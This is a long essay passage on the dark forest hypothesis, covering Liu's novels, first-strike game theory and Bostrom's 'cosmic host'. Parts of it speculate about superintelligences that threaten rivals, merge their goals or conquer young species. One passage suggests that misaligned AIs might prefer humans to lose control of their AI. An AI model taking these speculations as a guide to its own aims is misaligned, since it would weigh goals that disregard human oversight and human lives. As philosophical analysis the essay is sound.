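Luo Ji tests his theory by broadcasting the position of a star about fifty light-years away, and somebody destroys the star. He hibernates while he waits for the result, since the signal takes fifty years to reach the star and the light of the explosion takes another fifty to return.

When he wakes, about two centuries after the broadcast, humans have a fleet of some two thousand warships and expect to win. A single Trisolaran probe, a smooth droplet smaller than a lorry, destroys nearly all of them by ramming them. Luo Ji then defeats Trisolaris without any weapon that could damage the droplet. He arranges to broadcast the position of Trisolaris if the invasion goes ahead, which would also reveal Earth's. The Trisolarans turn their fleet aside and agree to help human science.

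His threat works because unknown hunters would carry it out for him. A weak civilisation needs only to know where the strong one lives and to have a transmitter that the strong one can't silence. But carrying out the threat would kill the weaker side too, so the stronger side has to believe that somebody would go through with it.

In *Death's End*, the third novel, humans appoint a Swordholder to control the transmitter. According to Zhang, the Trisolarans see about a 90 per cent chance that Luo Ji would use it. When Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer, replaces him, they put the chance at 10 per cent and attack at once, and she does not activate the transmitter.

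A people who put survival first could reasonably accept a one-in-ten risk of losing their planet, because their three suns have ruined their civilisation many times and they have a poor future there anyway. If survival is all that counts, they should attack whenever they are more likely to die out by staying at home than the Swordholder is to act. Cheng Xin therefore deters only a people with at least a nine-in-ten chance of surviving in peace, while Luo Ji deters almost anyone with a future to lose.

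Humans on a ship in deep space later make the broadcast after all, and an unknown civilisation destroys Trisolaris. Earth's neighbourhood is now exposed. Humans build cities behind the giant planets to survive an exploding sun, but the next attacker notices them and uses a weapon that flattens the solar system into two dimensions. Deterrence had given Earth some decades of peace, but it depended on one person's nerve.

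The novel also has a smaller dark forest among five human warships, each with about two thousand people aboard, that escape into deep space after the fleet's defeat. They don't have enough supplies for everyone, and their commanders realise that each ship would have a better chance if it destroyed the others. Zhang Beihai, the officer who had predicted the defeat, is seconds away from firing when another ship hits his. Luo Ji takes the battle as confirmation of his theory. But the crews share a species and a language and can talk without delay, so the usual reasons for a chain of suspicion are missing. They fight because of immediate scarcity, which is a much weaker motive for civilisations that each have their own sun.

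Zhang compares cosmic sociology with neorealism, a school of international relations that treats states as similar units, all seeking survival and unsure of one another's intentions. Luo Ji says of civilisations, "They're all identical." Zhang objects to the way Liu arranges the plot so that humane decisions lead to ruin and survival depends on ruthlessness. Cheng Xin's mercy has terrible results because of how Liu wrote the Trisolarans and the hunters.

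*SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* criticises models that treat an alien civilisation as one rational actor, since a civilisation probably contains many institutions with different aims. It adds that nobody can say what is rational for aliens without knowing their appetite for risk. A divided civilisation might never agree to attack, but one of its factions might attack without the others' consent. National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* calls it improbable that all civilisations would reach the same fearful conclusion and hide. This objection weakens the case for universal silence more than the case for danger, because a few civilisations that attack would be enough to make the forest deadly for the rest.

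### Berserkers and Inhibitors

Other novelists have imagined a galaxy full of killers that are not afraid of anyone. In the stories collected in *Berserker* (1967), the American writer Fred Saberhagen describes huge automated warships that a now-extinct people built to win a war against another species. The machines outlived both sides. They repair and copy themselves and go on killing because their makers programmed them to destroy all life.

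A threat like Luo Ji's would not work on a berserker, which values its survival only as a means to more killing. Saberhagen's humans survive because they are good at war, and the Carmpan, an older and gentler species, have to rely on them. A few people, whom the others call goodlife, serve the machines in the hope of dying later. The berserkers' strength does not depend on suspicion, and perfect communication among the living would not stop them, though it might help the living to unite.

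The Inhibitors in *Revelation Space* (2000) and its sequels, by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds, are more selective. These machines, left over from an ancient war, wipe out species that have begun to spread between the stars. They leave strange objects in space as bait to expose any species clever enough to investigate. About 900,000 years before the story begins, they destroyed the Amarantin, a birdlike people whose ruins human archaeologists are digging up. In *Redemption Ark* (2002), the Inhibitors kill because the Milky Way will collide with the Andromeda galaxy in about three billion years. They mean to guide the stars through it so that life can continue, and they think starfaring peoples would get in the way.

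A people that stayed on its own planet would be fairly safe from the Inhibitors, but not from Liu's hunters, who strike because it may later become a threat. The Inhibitors can wait because they have no rivals. They also kill without hatred and, by their own account, for the good of life in general, so it is hard to say whether a kinder version of them would act very differently.

### The Hobbesian trap

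The American economist Thomas Schelling gave an example of the problem in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and either may fire because he expects the other to fire first out of fear. Theorists call this a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

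A payoff table makes the trap clearer. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is Earth's payoff.

| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth refrains | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Earth strikes | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each side does better by refraining if the other refrains, with a payoff of 10 rather than 8, and by striking if the other strikes, with a payoff of 3 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both sides refrain, and in the other, both strike.

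Suppose Earth thinks its neighbour will strike with probability p. Refraining is then worth 10(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p, so striking is better when p is above 0.4. At even odds, refraining is worth 5 and striking 5.5. Theorists therefore call striking "risk-dominant", although both sides would be much better off with peace.

Fear can also spread from a minority to everyone. Suppose a fifth of civilisations are malicious and certain to strike. Another quarter are nervous and will strike if they think the risk of an attack is above 15 per cent. The malicious fifth puts the risk above that level, so 45 per cent of civilisations will strike. This exceeds the 40 per cent threshold above which the remaining majority, who have the payoffs in the table, should strike too. The chain of suspicion has led every civilisation to strike, though four-fifths of them never wanted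 to harm anybody.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argued that first contact could be a trap of this kind, because humans and aliens would not be able to explain themselves to each other. Many philosophers of language hold that words get their meaning from use in a shared setting. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do as they speak. Civilisations exchanging radio signals between stars have no shared setting, and a reply may take centuries. Without communication, fear could drive both sides to the risk-dominant choice. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis therefore considered it dangerous even to publish the location of an alien civilisation. They did not recommend a first strike, and said that conclusion might be premature.

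Six years later, Jebari and Asker (2024) changed the argument in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They pointed out that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen. For example, suppose the chance of having such a close neighbour is one in a thousand if civilisations are rare and one in two if they are common. Finding one would then multiply the odds that civilisations are common rather than rare by five hundred. If many civilisations exist and both Earth and its neighbour have survived, something probably keeps civilisations from attacking. If both sides see this, each can expect the other not to attack, and p may drop below 0.4.

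This is a good reply to a frightened strategist, but it does not identify what has kept the peace. Shared norms, distance or concealment could each explain it. Liu's hunters also live side by side for ages, because they have not yet found one another. Whether an observed neighbour is evidence of safety depends on whether it has been hiding. A neighbour that has been noisy for ten thousand years and come to no harm would be far more reassuring than one that somebody has only just noticed.

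Formal models support staying silent more than striking first. In *Dark Forest Theory*, a derivation published on his website, Changkun Ou (2026) found that silence follows under weak conditions. Striking a detected neighbour is only one of two equilibria in his model, and it is the safer one only when strikes usually succeed. In the payoff table, for example, if unreliable weapons reduce the value of striking a peaceful neighbour from 8 to 5, Earth should strike only when p is above 0.625. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* finds that when both friendly and belligerent listeners exist, the best policy is to signal at a rate roughly inverse to the risk, which may be very low but is not zero.

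The technological explosion makes peace harder. Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, modelled civilisations that reason about one another's reasoning. A strong civilisation may attack first if it expects another to overtake it and is unsure what the other will then want. Their model makes striking easy, because an attack arrives instantly and destroys any weaker target. Political scientists have found a similar danger between states. A rising state may promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise later, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it can still win.

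### Other hunters, and the fear of punishment

Navarro and Pereau (2026) model several of Liu's situations as games in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*. In their survival game, Earth and Trisolaris know of each other and suspect that others exist. A civilisation that reveals its position invites destruction, so hiding is the best choice whatever the others do. Their deterrence game models Luo Ji's standoff, in which a broadcast would lead to the destruction of both planets.

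Another of their games models which civilisations will shoot once a planet's position is public. The other civilisations all want the planet destroyed, but each would rather someone else fired. If the planet's destruction is worth v to each of them and a launch uses resources worth c, a civilisation is indifferent between launching and holding back when the chance that nobody else will launch is c/v. As the number of these civilisations grows, the chance that at least one of them fires approaches 1 − c/v.

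If a hunter must give up a tenth of what it gains in order to launch, two hunters would destroy the planet with probability 0.99. A thousand hunters would do so with probability 0.90, although each fires only about once in 430 cases. Having many hunters therefore gives the planet little protection, even if nearly all of them hold back. Navarro and Pereau say that "a world-killer will always emerge", which is a little too strong, because the probability stays below one and falls to zero if a hunter must give up more than it gains. The game also assumes that every hunter wants the planet destroyed.

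Striking first may be riskier than it looks. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, compared the dark forest with the early Cold War, when some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten the United States. A study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff put such a plan to President Eisenhower in 1954. The planners reasoned that war was inevitable and would be worse if it came later. Korhonen calls this logic mathematically sound, but it works only if the yearly risk of war does not keep falling. The United States did not attack, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because losing even one city would have been a disaster. Submarines that could survive a first strike later made retaliation almost certain.

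Korhonen thinks deterrence could work even better between the stars than on Earth. Attacks would take decades to arrive, so the victim would have no reason to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which removes most of the risk of accidental war. A people facing extinction would also have little reason to limit its revenge.

But a very backward victim could not retaliate. Korhonen answers that nobody would gain by destroying a people that can never do harm, and that any people worth fearing can hit back. This answer does not account for the technological explosion, which may make a people that cannot hit back today dangerous in five hundred years. Liu's hunters want to strike during that interval.

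Korhonen's other argument covers part of the gap. An attacker has to find all of the victim's settlements, hit them, destroy them and escape punishment by any other civilisation, including those it has not detected. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each step, its chance of succeeding at all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. That leaves a 19 per cent chance of punishment. Whether this is too high depends on the risk of leaving the victim alone, which his formula does not include. A civilisation that expected a 50 per cent chance of destruction by its neighbour would accept a 19 per cent chance of punishment.

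Korhonen also notes that a message from the stars could be a trap, sent to lure hostile civilisations into the open and destroy them, so a paranoid hunter would hesitate to shoot at a noisy target. Korhonen considers sending messages fairly low in risk and worries more about interstellar probes, since any ship fast enough to travel between stars could also be used as a weapon. Chao Yu made a related point about Liu's forest in 2015. A hunter who shoots a child by a campfire may draw the attention of better hunters, so Yu advised civilisations to hide and leave others alone.

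### The players nobody has seen

Yu and Korhonen put their point about unseen witnesses mainly in words. Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, has turned it into a theorem. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a preprint that nobody has yet peer-reviewed, looks at sixteen treatments of whether one agent should strike another first. Ten of them, including the two-player game of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and the model of Kuusela and Roy, assume that all the players are known. Dam calls this a closed roster. On an open roster, no agent can be certain that its list of neighbours is complete. (He did not choose the sixteen by any fixed rule, and warns that the count does not describe the literature as a whole.)

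In his model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located a neighbour. It can strike, collaborate or do neither. Time passes in steps, and the agent prefers the option that maximises the expected number of steps it starts alive.

In Dam's main example, the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. Its own strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aggressor, and the aggressor's attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the agent. Over three steps, with nobody else involved, the agent's chances of still existing are as follows.

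| Course | Start of step 1 | Start of step 2 | Start of step 3 | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.730 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

The first two columns of chances are the same because nobody attacks the agent in step 1. If the agent strikes, the aggressor has a 0.1 chance of surviving and then a 0.99 chance of killing the agent in step 2, which gives a 0.099 chance of a fatal attack. The agent therefore reaches step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.901, or 0.730. If it does nothing, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.008. Striking gains the agent 0.722 of a step on average, so it looks clearly better.

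Now suppose that unseen agents may act, and that what they do could depend on what they see. The worst case for striking is that they would kill an agent that strikes and protect one that holds back. The agent reaches the start of step 2 with probability 0.9 in any case, so the unseen agents can affect only the last column. A striker would then have almost no chance of reaching step 3, while an agent that holds back would have a chance of almost 0.9, so striking loses about 0.9 of a step compared with holding back.

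If the agent gives this worst case a probability of w and otherwise expects nobody to interfere, the average advantage of striking is 0.722(1 − w) − 0.9w. This is zero when

w = 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

So if the agent thinks there is at most a 44.5 per cent chance that an unseen agent will act, striking is the better choice whatever it believes unseen agents would do. Above that figure, holding back is better under some beliefs about what they would do.

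Over longer periods, Dam's general formula for the threshold is m / (m + a(n − 1)). Here m is the advantage of the favoured course when nobody else acts, a is the chance of getting through a quiet step, and n is the number of steps after the first. With n = 200, striking the aggressor gains about 7.29 steps. A longer period would add little to this gain, because an agent with a one-in-ten risk of perishing in each step can expect only about ten steps in all. But unseen protectors could keep the agent alive for nearly the whole period, which would be worth up to 0.9 × 199, or 179.1 steps. The threshold is then 7.29 / (7.29 + 179.1), or 0.039. So if there is even a 4 per cent chance that somebody unseen will act, the case for striking depends on what else the agent believes.

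Most of this fall comes from possible rescuers. Dam also gives thresholds for a universe in which unseen agents may attack but never help.

| Steps after the first | Unseen agents may attack or help | Unseen agents never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Without rescuers, the threshold stays just below one half, and those figures are more relevant for a reader who doubts that anyone out there rescues strangers. The low figure of 0.039 requires both rescuers and help so good that the agent becomes nearly immortal. If help could raise the agent's chance of surviving a step to only 95 per cent, Dam's formula for limited help would put the threshold at about 0.30 over the same two hundred steps.

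An argument for a first strike based only on the neighbour depends on nobody else being likely to step in. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action whenever an unseen agent could be close enough to respond in the next step. In that case, the argument fails if there is an even chance that an unseen agent will act, unless the agent considering the strike knows that every other course would destroy it.

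Striking a known aggressor could still be an agent's best choice. The agent might think it 80 per cent likely that unseen agents will act, but also think that they would behave the same way whatever it did. It would need a reason for that second belief, though, and facts about the aggressor cannot provide one. The theorem also limits arguments for peace. For a neighbour that returns collaboration, the threshold for collaborating rather than doing neither is 0.459 over sixty steps, but it rises to 0.85 if no unseen agent would help.

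Distance makes the simple argument more reliable, because an unseen agent cannot respond until it knows what has happened. Over six steps, the threshold for striking the aggressor rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the quickest possible reply takes five steps instead of one. But no agent in Dam's model can rule out an unseen agent nearby, so it cannot be sure that a reply would take that long.

A strike can even protect the agent that makes it, by drawing an attack from a weaker enemy. In one of Dam's examples, which is contrived, a strong attacker and a weak one are both watching, and each can attack only once. If the agent strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to the weak attacker, which fires first and usually fails. The strong attacker is then less sure that its target is still there and uses its weapon elsewhere. The agent survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97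 if it had kept quiet.

Dam also makes the chain of suspicion more exact. In his model, an agent can prove its aim only by launching a strike that it knows it will not survive, because only a berserker, an agent that values destruction for its own sake, would choose to do so. An agent that wants only to survive therefore has no way to prove it.

The model is much simpler than any real conflict. The agent picks one course and keeps to it, although Dam shows that the limit of one half still holds if it can choose again at every step. Attacks either destroy their target or leave it unchanged, and a strike has no downside for the attacker unless the strike itself would destroy it. The agent knows the chances of survival and of a successful attack. The example's arithmetic is easy to check by hand, but nobody has independently reviewed the longer proofs. A critic could also reject the rule that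 a cautious agent should consider every possible belief about strangers, since some of those beliefs are rather far-fetched, such as one in which strangers kill everyone who strikes and protect everyone else.

Luo Ji's experiment showed that somebody out there destroys a star after its position is broadcast. But he only broadcast the position and did not fire at the star himself, so he learned nothing about how other hunters respond when they see a shot.

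## Safety through norms among the strong: the cosmic host

A superintelligence has as much reason as Earth to worry about unseen agents, because some may be far stronger than it is. The view that norms protect the weak starts from this worry. If nearly every agent is weak compared with some other, the strong have a reason to accept rules about how to treat the weak, and those rules may also cover the weakest peoples.

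Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which sums up the idea, is to treat inferiors as one would want to be treated by superiors. In his 1993 essay, Vinge recalled hearing the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it. He added that most of his friends did not believe in it because its payoff is so hard to state in game theory. Someone who receives an ordinary favour may return it, but a superintelligence that spares humans gets nothing back from them and has done nothing for the stronger agent whose mercy it may one day need.

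A civilisation gains from following the rule only if sparing the weak goes together with being spared by the strong. Suppose that sparing the weak means giving up c, that mercy from a superior is worth b, and that sparing the weak raises the chance of mercy by q. The civilisation then gains in expectation when qb is greater than c. A galaxy-spanning civilisation that leaves one solar system alone gives up about one star in a hundred billion. If mercy would let it keep the whole galaxy, q has to exceed only one in a hundred billion. But nobody can estimate so small a change in probability, and q could just as well be negative, for instance if the superior despises agents that leave resources unused. Defending the rule therefore requires a reason to think that q is positive and not tiny.

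The rule also does not specify what good treatment is. Yudkowsky's Superhappies would be glad if a superior species took away their pain, so they could follow the rule and still remake humanity. The Washington lawyer Andrew Haley saw this difficulty in the 1950s. In a talk to the International Astronautical Congress in Rome, reported by Time, he proposed a "metalaw" for dealing with other kinds of beings: "We must treat them as they desire to be treated." Haley's version would stop the Superhappies from remaking humanity, but it would also stop the humans from intervening against the Babyeaters.

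### Bostrom's host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft outline, is the fullest statement of this view. The cosmic host is the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, including any other universes. Its members might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans live.

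Bostrom thinks that a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several ways for one to exist. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, simulated people may far outnumber the originals. In that case, a person who cannot tell which they are is probably simulated, and somebody must be running the simulation. The universe may also be infinite, as it is if it is flat or open, much the same everywhere and simple in its overall shape. It would then contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if hardly any galaxy produces one. String theory and some theories of cosmic inflation also allow for a vast number of other universes. Bostrom adds gods, for readers who believe in them, and the superintelligences that humans may build.

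The argument from size has good astronomical support, but it places most of the host too far away ever to affect anyone on Earth. If one galaxy in 10³⁰ produced a superintelligence, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many. The observable universe, with perhaps 10¹² galaxies, would almost certainly contain none. Bostrom himself doubts that it contains other civilisations. A simulator would have full physical access to Earth, but the case for one depends on what advanced civilisations choose to do with their computers. A universe could also be full of superintelligences that dominate only their own neighbourhoods and have never agreed on anything.

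A host might still influence places outside its reach. In a region it controls, it could help or harm something that distant people care about, depending on how it predicts those people will behave. If they know this, they have a reason to behave as it wishes. It could also wait, because a people now out of reach may later meet one of its members or build a superintelligence that joins it. Even a host with complete physical control might hold back. Bostrom imagines parents who could inject their child with a serum that would make the child want to take over the family farm. They may refuse out of respect for the child but still hope the child will choose the farm.

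### Bargaining without contact

*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, explains how prediction could replace communication. Two players in separate rooms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain, so each can check whether the other would accept and keep a deal to cooperate, and cooperate only if so. Alexander calls this acausal trade, because no message leaves either room and neither player causes the other to do anything.

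Real predictions would be less reliable. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If the other player's choice matches one's own with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies of one program would easily match that often, but two machines built by unrelated species might not.

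Some decision theorists would reject the calculation. They would say that the other player has already chosen, so one's own choice cannot affect that choice, and defecting gains something either way. Alexander answers that anyone designing a machine in advance would want it to keep such deals. That is a good reason for the designer, but it is less clear that a machine nobody designed this way would come to keep them, and bargaining without contact fails if too few machines do.

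Superintelligences that do meet could go further and perform what Alexander calls a values handshake. For example, if one wants to turn the universe into paperclips and has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against another that wants thumbtacks, both could rewrite themselves as a single machine that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in the ratio 60 to 40. They would avoid the losses of war and could use every star for whichever product it suits. Similarly, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) supposes that if America and Russia built the first two intelligent machines, the machines would hold a summit conference and presumably merge.

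### "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

Alexander had already written a story about such a bargain under the pen name Yvain (2011), and he later posted it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, as *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*. A machine called 9-tsiak wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago, with the goal of maximising a quantity called A. Within milliseconds it works out that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any rival even a few days older will crush it. It could spend thousands of years building weapons terrible enough to force the rival to offer terms, but it reasons that if it can negotiate later, it can do so now. It seals off part of its mind, builds a model there of the rival it most fears, and asks the model for terms of surrender.

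The model, Older Brother, is frightened too. Even the oldest machine in the universe woke up not knowing it was the oldest and expecting to be crushed. Older Brother describes two stars a thousand light-years apart, with civilisations at about the same stage. A machine that wakes at one star cannot know whether another woke at the other within the last thousand years. So both should adopt the same policy from the start, in which the stronger one spares the weaker and protects its values as long as this is not too inconvenient.

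The pact works like insurance, so its value to a machine depends on the machine's attitude to risk. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker of two. Without the pact, the stronger machine gets all the stars. With it, the stronger keeps nine-tenths and the weaker gets a tenth. A machine that values every star equally gains nothing from the pact, because it expects half the stars either way. A machine that values each extra star less than the last is better off with the pact. If its utility is the square root of its share, for example, its expected utility is 0.5 without the pact and ½(√0.9 + √0.1), or about 0.63, with it.

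One reader of the story objected that a machine with an unlimited appetite for paperclips would rather gamble on winning the whole universe than settle for half. The objection is right about machines that can win without much destruction. But if a war would ruin a tenth of the stars, a machine with even odds of winning would get only 45% of them on average, so even the paperclip machine should agree to take half.

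Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare the biological species that would one day build him, because he cannot promote his values if he never exists. 9-tsiak replies that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother then threatens that, if he does exist, he will destroy any superintelligence that had not committed itself to sparing his makers in the case where he did not exist. 9-tsiak points out that by then Older Brother would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

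He refers it to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a man stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if she foresees that he will pay her once they reach town. He gains nothing by paying once he is there, but if he would refuse for that reason, she won't rescue him. 9-tsiak accepts and promises to leave alone every system that has a sentient species or might produce one, to send no signals or probes there, and to hide its own engineering works.

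In the year 2114, a man asks humanity's superintelligence, the Demiurge, why no aliens ever colonised Earth. The Demiurge says it prevented this, although it is only sixty years old. The bargain has kept Earth safe from conquest for four billion years, but it has also left humans without help against plagues and asteroids, and with a false picture of the sky.

Another reader thought that 9-tsiak had given in too easily. A machine considering the rule already exists, and a rival that it prevents from being built can never take revenge. On this reader's view, the machine should make peace with the machines it meets and conquer every species that has not yet built one, much as established firms might collude to keep out new competitors. The story answers that other machines would punish a conqueror, since each wants the rule to have protected its own makers. But they would have to fight an opponent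 that may have gained resources from its conquests, for the sake of species that may produce more competitors. The threat is credible only if most superintelligences keep commitments that no longer benefit them, as the hitchhiker has to.

### Unity, indifference or war

Superintelligences could also develop common norms because they have come to want the same things. Bostrom mentions the old belief that all sufficiently enlightened minds agree. He also suggests that societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves might drift towards the same values. Even civilisations that fail to give their AIs the intended goals might, he writes, nearly all fail in the same direction. Where values still differ, members that meet could develop norms as human groups do, and members that never meet could model one another's choices. Taking this modelling to its limit, one commenter on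 *Acausal normalcy* argued that there is a single best compromise among all the values in the universe, and that one's own values should affect one's actions only a little.

Bostrom allows that the cosmic host could be a single being, a harmonious community, a group of independent members with unrelated aims, or a group in open conflict. He thinks norms might take hold even in that last case, since two countries at war may both wish for an arbiter strong enough to make them stop.

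Critics question whether the host's members would have enough common ground to sustain such norms. They would have to reason in ways that others can predict, care about distant places, keep agreements across enormous delays, and have overlapping goals. A newcomer would also have to be able to discover what they had agreed. If each of these five conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

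The astronomer Charles Lineweaver has argued that evolution has no general tendency to produce human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, are clever and dexterous but have not developed advanced technology. An alien mind could likewise be well adapted to its surroundings and have nothing resembling human bargaining. An advanced civilisation also might not care what strangers do. Lem suggested in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that some might shut themselves inside their own environment. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that others might sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Such a civilisation would guard its stores of energy but have little use for a treaty.

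Defenders can reply that indifferent civilisations do not affect the argument, because the host consists by definition of those whose preferences dominate, and a few ambitious civilisations would be enough to form one. This reply supports the existence of a host but does not necessarily make weaker civilisations safe, because a civilisation can want to shape distant regions without being kind, as Stapledon's mad worlds did.

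### The zoo hypothesis

The simplest norm the strong might adopt is to leave young civilisations alone. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, revisits a 1973 paper in which the American astronomer John A. Ball proposed that advanced civilisations have set Earth aside as a wilderness area or zoo. Ball expected humans never to find these civilisations, because they do not want to be found. Nielsen imagines a million-year-old civilisation that could easily have watched all ten thousand years of human civilisation, which would be only 1 per cent of its own history.

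According to Centauri Dreams, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch recently argued in *Nature Astronomy* that some form of the zoo hypothesis may well explain why nobody has found aliens in the solar system. In Good's version, "Chief Entities" keep order in the galactic zoo, and without them self-replicating machines would have taken it over long ago.

India's ban on outsiders approaching North Sentinel Island, whose people attack visitors, is a close human parallel. The islanders never negotiated the ban and have nothing that India needs. Officials imposed it partly because outside diseases had killed most of the people on neighbouring islands. The ban protects the Sentinelese well, but some fishermen and at least one missionary have broken it.

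A galactic rule would have the same problem over a much longer time. Suppose a hundred civilisations observe it, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it in any given century. The chance that at least one breaks it is about 10 per cent over ten thousand years, and more than 99.99 per cent over a million. The risk is higher still if factions within a civilisation can act alone. The zoo therefore needs wardens who can catch offenders before they reach the protected civilisations. Wardens make the zoo safer against accidents, but the protected civilisations then depend on them as well as on the rule.

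Some writers doubt that isolation is good for the isolated civilisation. *Xenology*, a long survey of ideas about alien life, quotes the anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, who thought it wrong to protect a culture as though it had become perfect, because all cultures change. People can also die when a stronger civilisation doesn't interfere, as they did on the Earth that Banks's Contact ship left alone. But contact is hard to reverse, whereas a civilisation that has stayed away can still make contact later.

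A silent sky does little to favour the hypothesis over its rivals. The galaxy would look the same from Earth if it held Ball's keepers, Liu's hidden hunters or nobody else at all. It would also look the same if it held the machines in Alexander's story, which leave young species alone because they fear one another.

### A bargain to which the weak bring nothing

Norms among the strong could easily stop at the strong. Human empires have often made treaties with one another about territories whose inhabitants had no say, and a pact between superintelligences might divide up the inhabited planets in the same spirit. (Whether humans could offer a superintelligence anything in direct trade is a separate matter.)

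The essay on Slate Star Codex supposes that superintelligences across many universes merge their values into an average. Some will have had kind makers, so the average will include some concern for mortals. Even a very small amount might be enough to protect them. If that concern has a thousandth of the total weight, and sparing every inhabited system takes a billionth of the total resources, the other members have little reason to object. It would not be enough if other members actively wanted the inhabited planets gone.

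Alexander also points out that mortals may later build a superintelligence, which could make decent treatment of its makers a condition of joining the pact. This would give the pact's members a reason to treat a young species well before it builds one. They would have no such reason to respect a species that will never build a superintelligence, or one whose superintelligence does not care about it. If AI develops the strange aims that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, humans would have no advocate.

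His third answer is that mortals can offer the pact their actions in places it cannot reach. They might earn provisional membership by acting there as the pact would wish, and the pact could repay them where it does have power, perhaps by simulating them after death. Alexander notices that he has more or less reinvented religion. Mortals would have to work for a reward they could not confirm, from a being whose wishes they could only guess.

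A more philosophical argument would give the weak extra weight. Suppose God tells you that He tossed a coin and it came up heads, and He asks you for $5. Had it come up tails, He would have given you $1,000,000, but only if He predicted that you would pay after heads. Once you know that the coin came up heads, paying just costs you $5. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5, or $499,997.50. Similarly, a superintelligence that might have turned out weak has a reason to favour rules that are generous to the weak, even after it learns that it is strong.

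This reasoning resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. If the strong reason this way, the weak have real hope. But somebody has to decide which other positions the strong should imagine themselves in. A paperclip machine might accept that it could have been a weaker paperclip machine but see no sense in the idea that it could have been a fishing village. If it did accept that it could have been a fishing village, it would be hard to say why it couldn't also have been a bacterium.

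Bostrom leaves the weighting open and lists several possible voting rules. The choice would matter enormously to a small civilisation, such as present-day humanity in a host whose only other member was a galaxy-spanning civilisation of 10²⁰ people.

| Rule | Humanity's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One civilisation, one vote | One half |
| One person, one vote | About 8 in 100 billion |
| Votes in proportion to energy use | About 5 in 10²⁵ |

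Bostrom thinks that a newcomer should not insist on the rule it likes best. The larger civilisation in the table can follow this advice more easily than the smaller one.

### If the norms are harsh

The host's norms need not be gentle. Bostrom accepts that they might reflect members' preferences in proportion to their power. He writes that if the host consists mostly of AIs that went wrong in the same way, it might prefer that humans also fail to control their own AI, because that AI would share its goal. But members that each want reward for themselves would have no use for another machine that wants its own reward, and might want it to work for them instead. A reader of Alexander's story added that superintelligences might study young species to guess which would build something dangerous. Such a host could have a norm that requires its members to destroy some species early. A united host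 of this kind would be worse for the weak than a divided one, because they could not turn to anyone else for help.

Bostrom nevertheless gives newcomers both prudential and moral reasons to comply. The prudential reason is that the host may treat them according to how they behave. The moral reasons depend on what morality is. Cosmic norms, or some idealised version of them, might partly determine which actions are right, much as a society's conventions make some behaviour rude. Even if they don't, newcomers may owe them some respect. Bostrom's examples are a traveller whose companions in a sleeping compartment all want the window open, a guest in somebody else's house, and an immigrant who obeys laws he thinks mildly harmful. If morality is instead a matter of fact, beings with far greater knowledge are more likely than humans to have discovered it.

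The comparisons are persuasive because they involve only small sacrifices. A train passenger should put up with a draught, but he need not risk his life to give the others more room. The guest and the immigrant also chose to come, whereas humans have always lived on Earth and nobody has told them the rules. If a rule holds only because the stronger side can enforce it, obeying may be prudent without being a moral duty. Even a being that knew everything about morality might not care about it. Humans also have no way at present to learn the host's opinions. Bostrom suggests imagining how a question would look to a disinterested observer or to a species with a different evolutionary history, and keeping resources in reserve until humans can ask the host.

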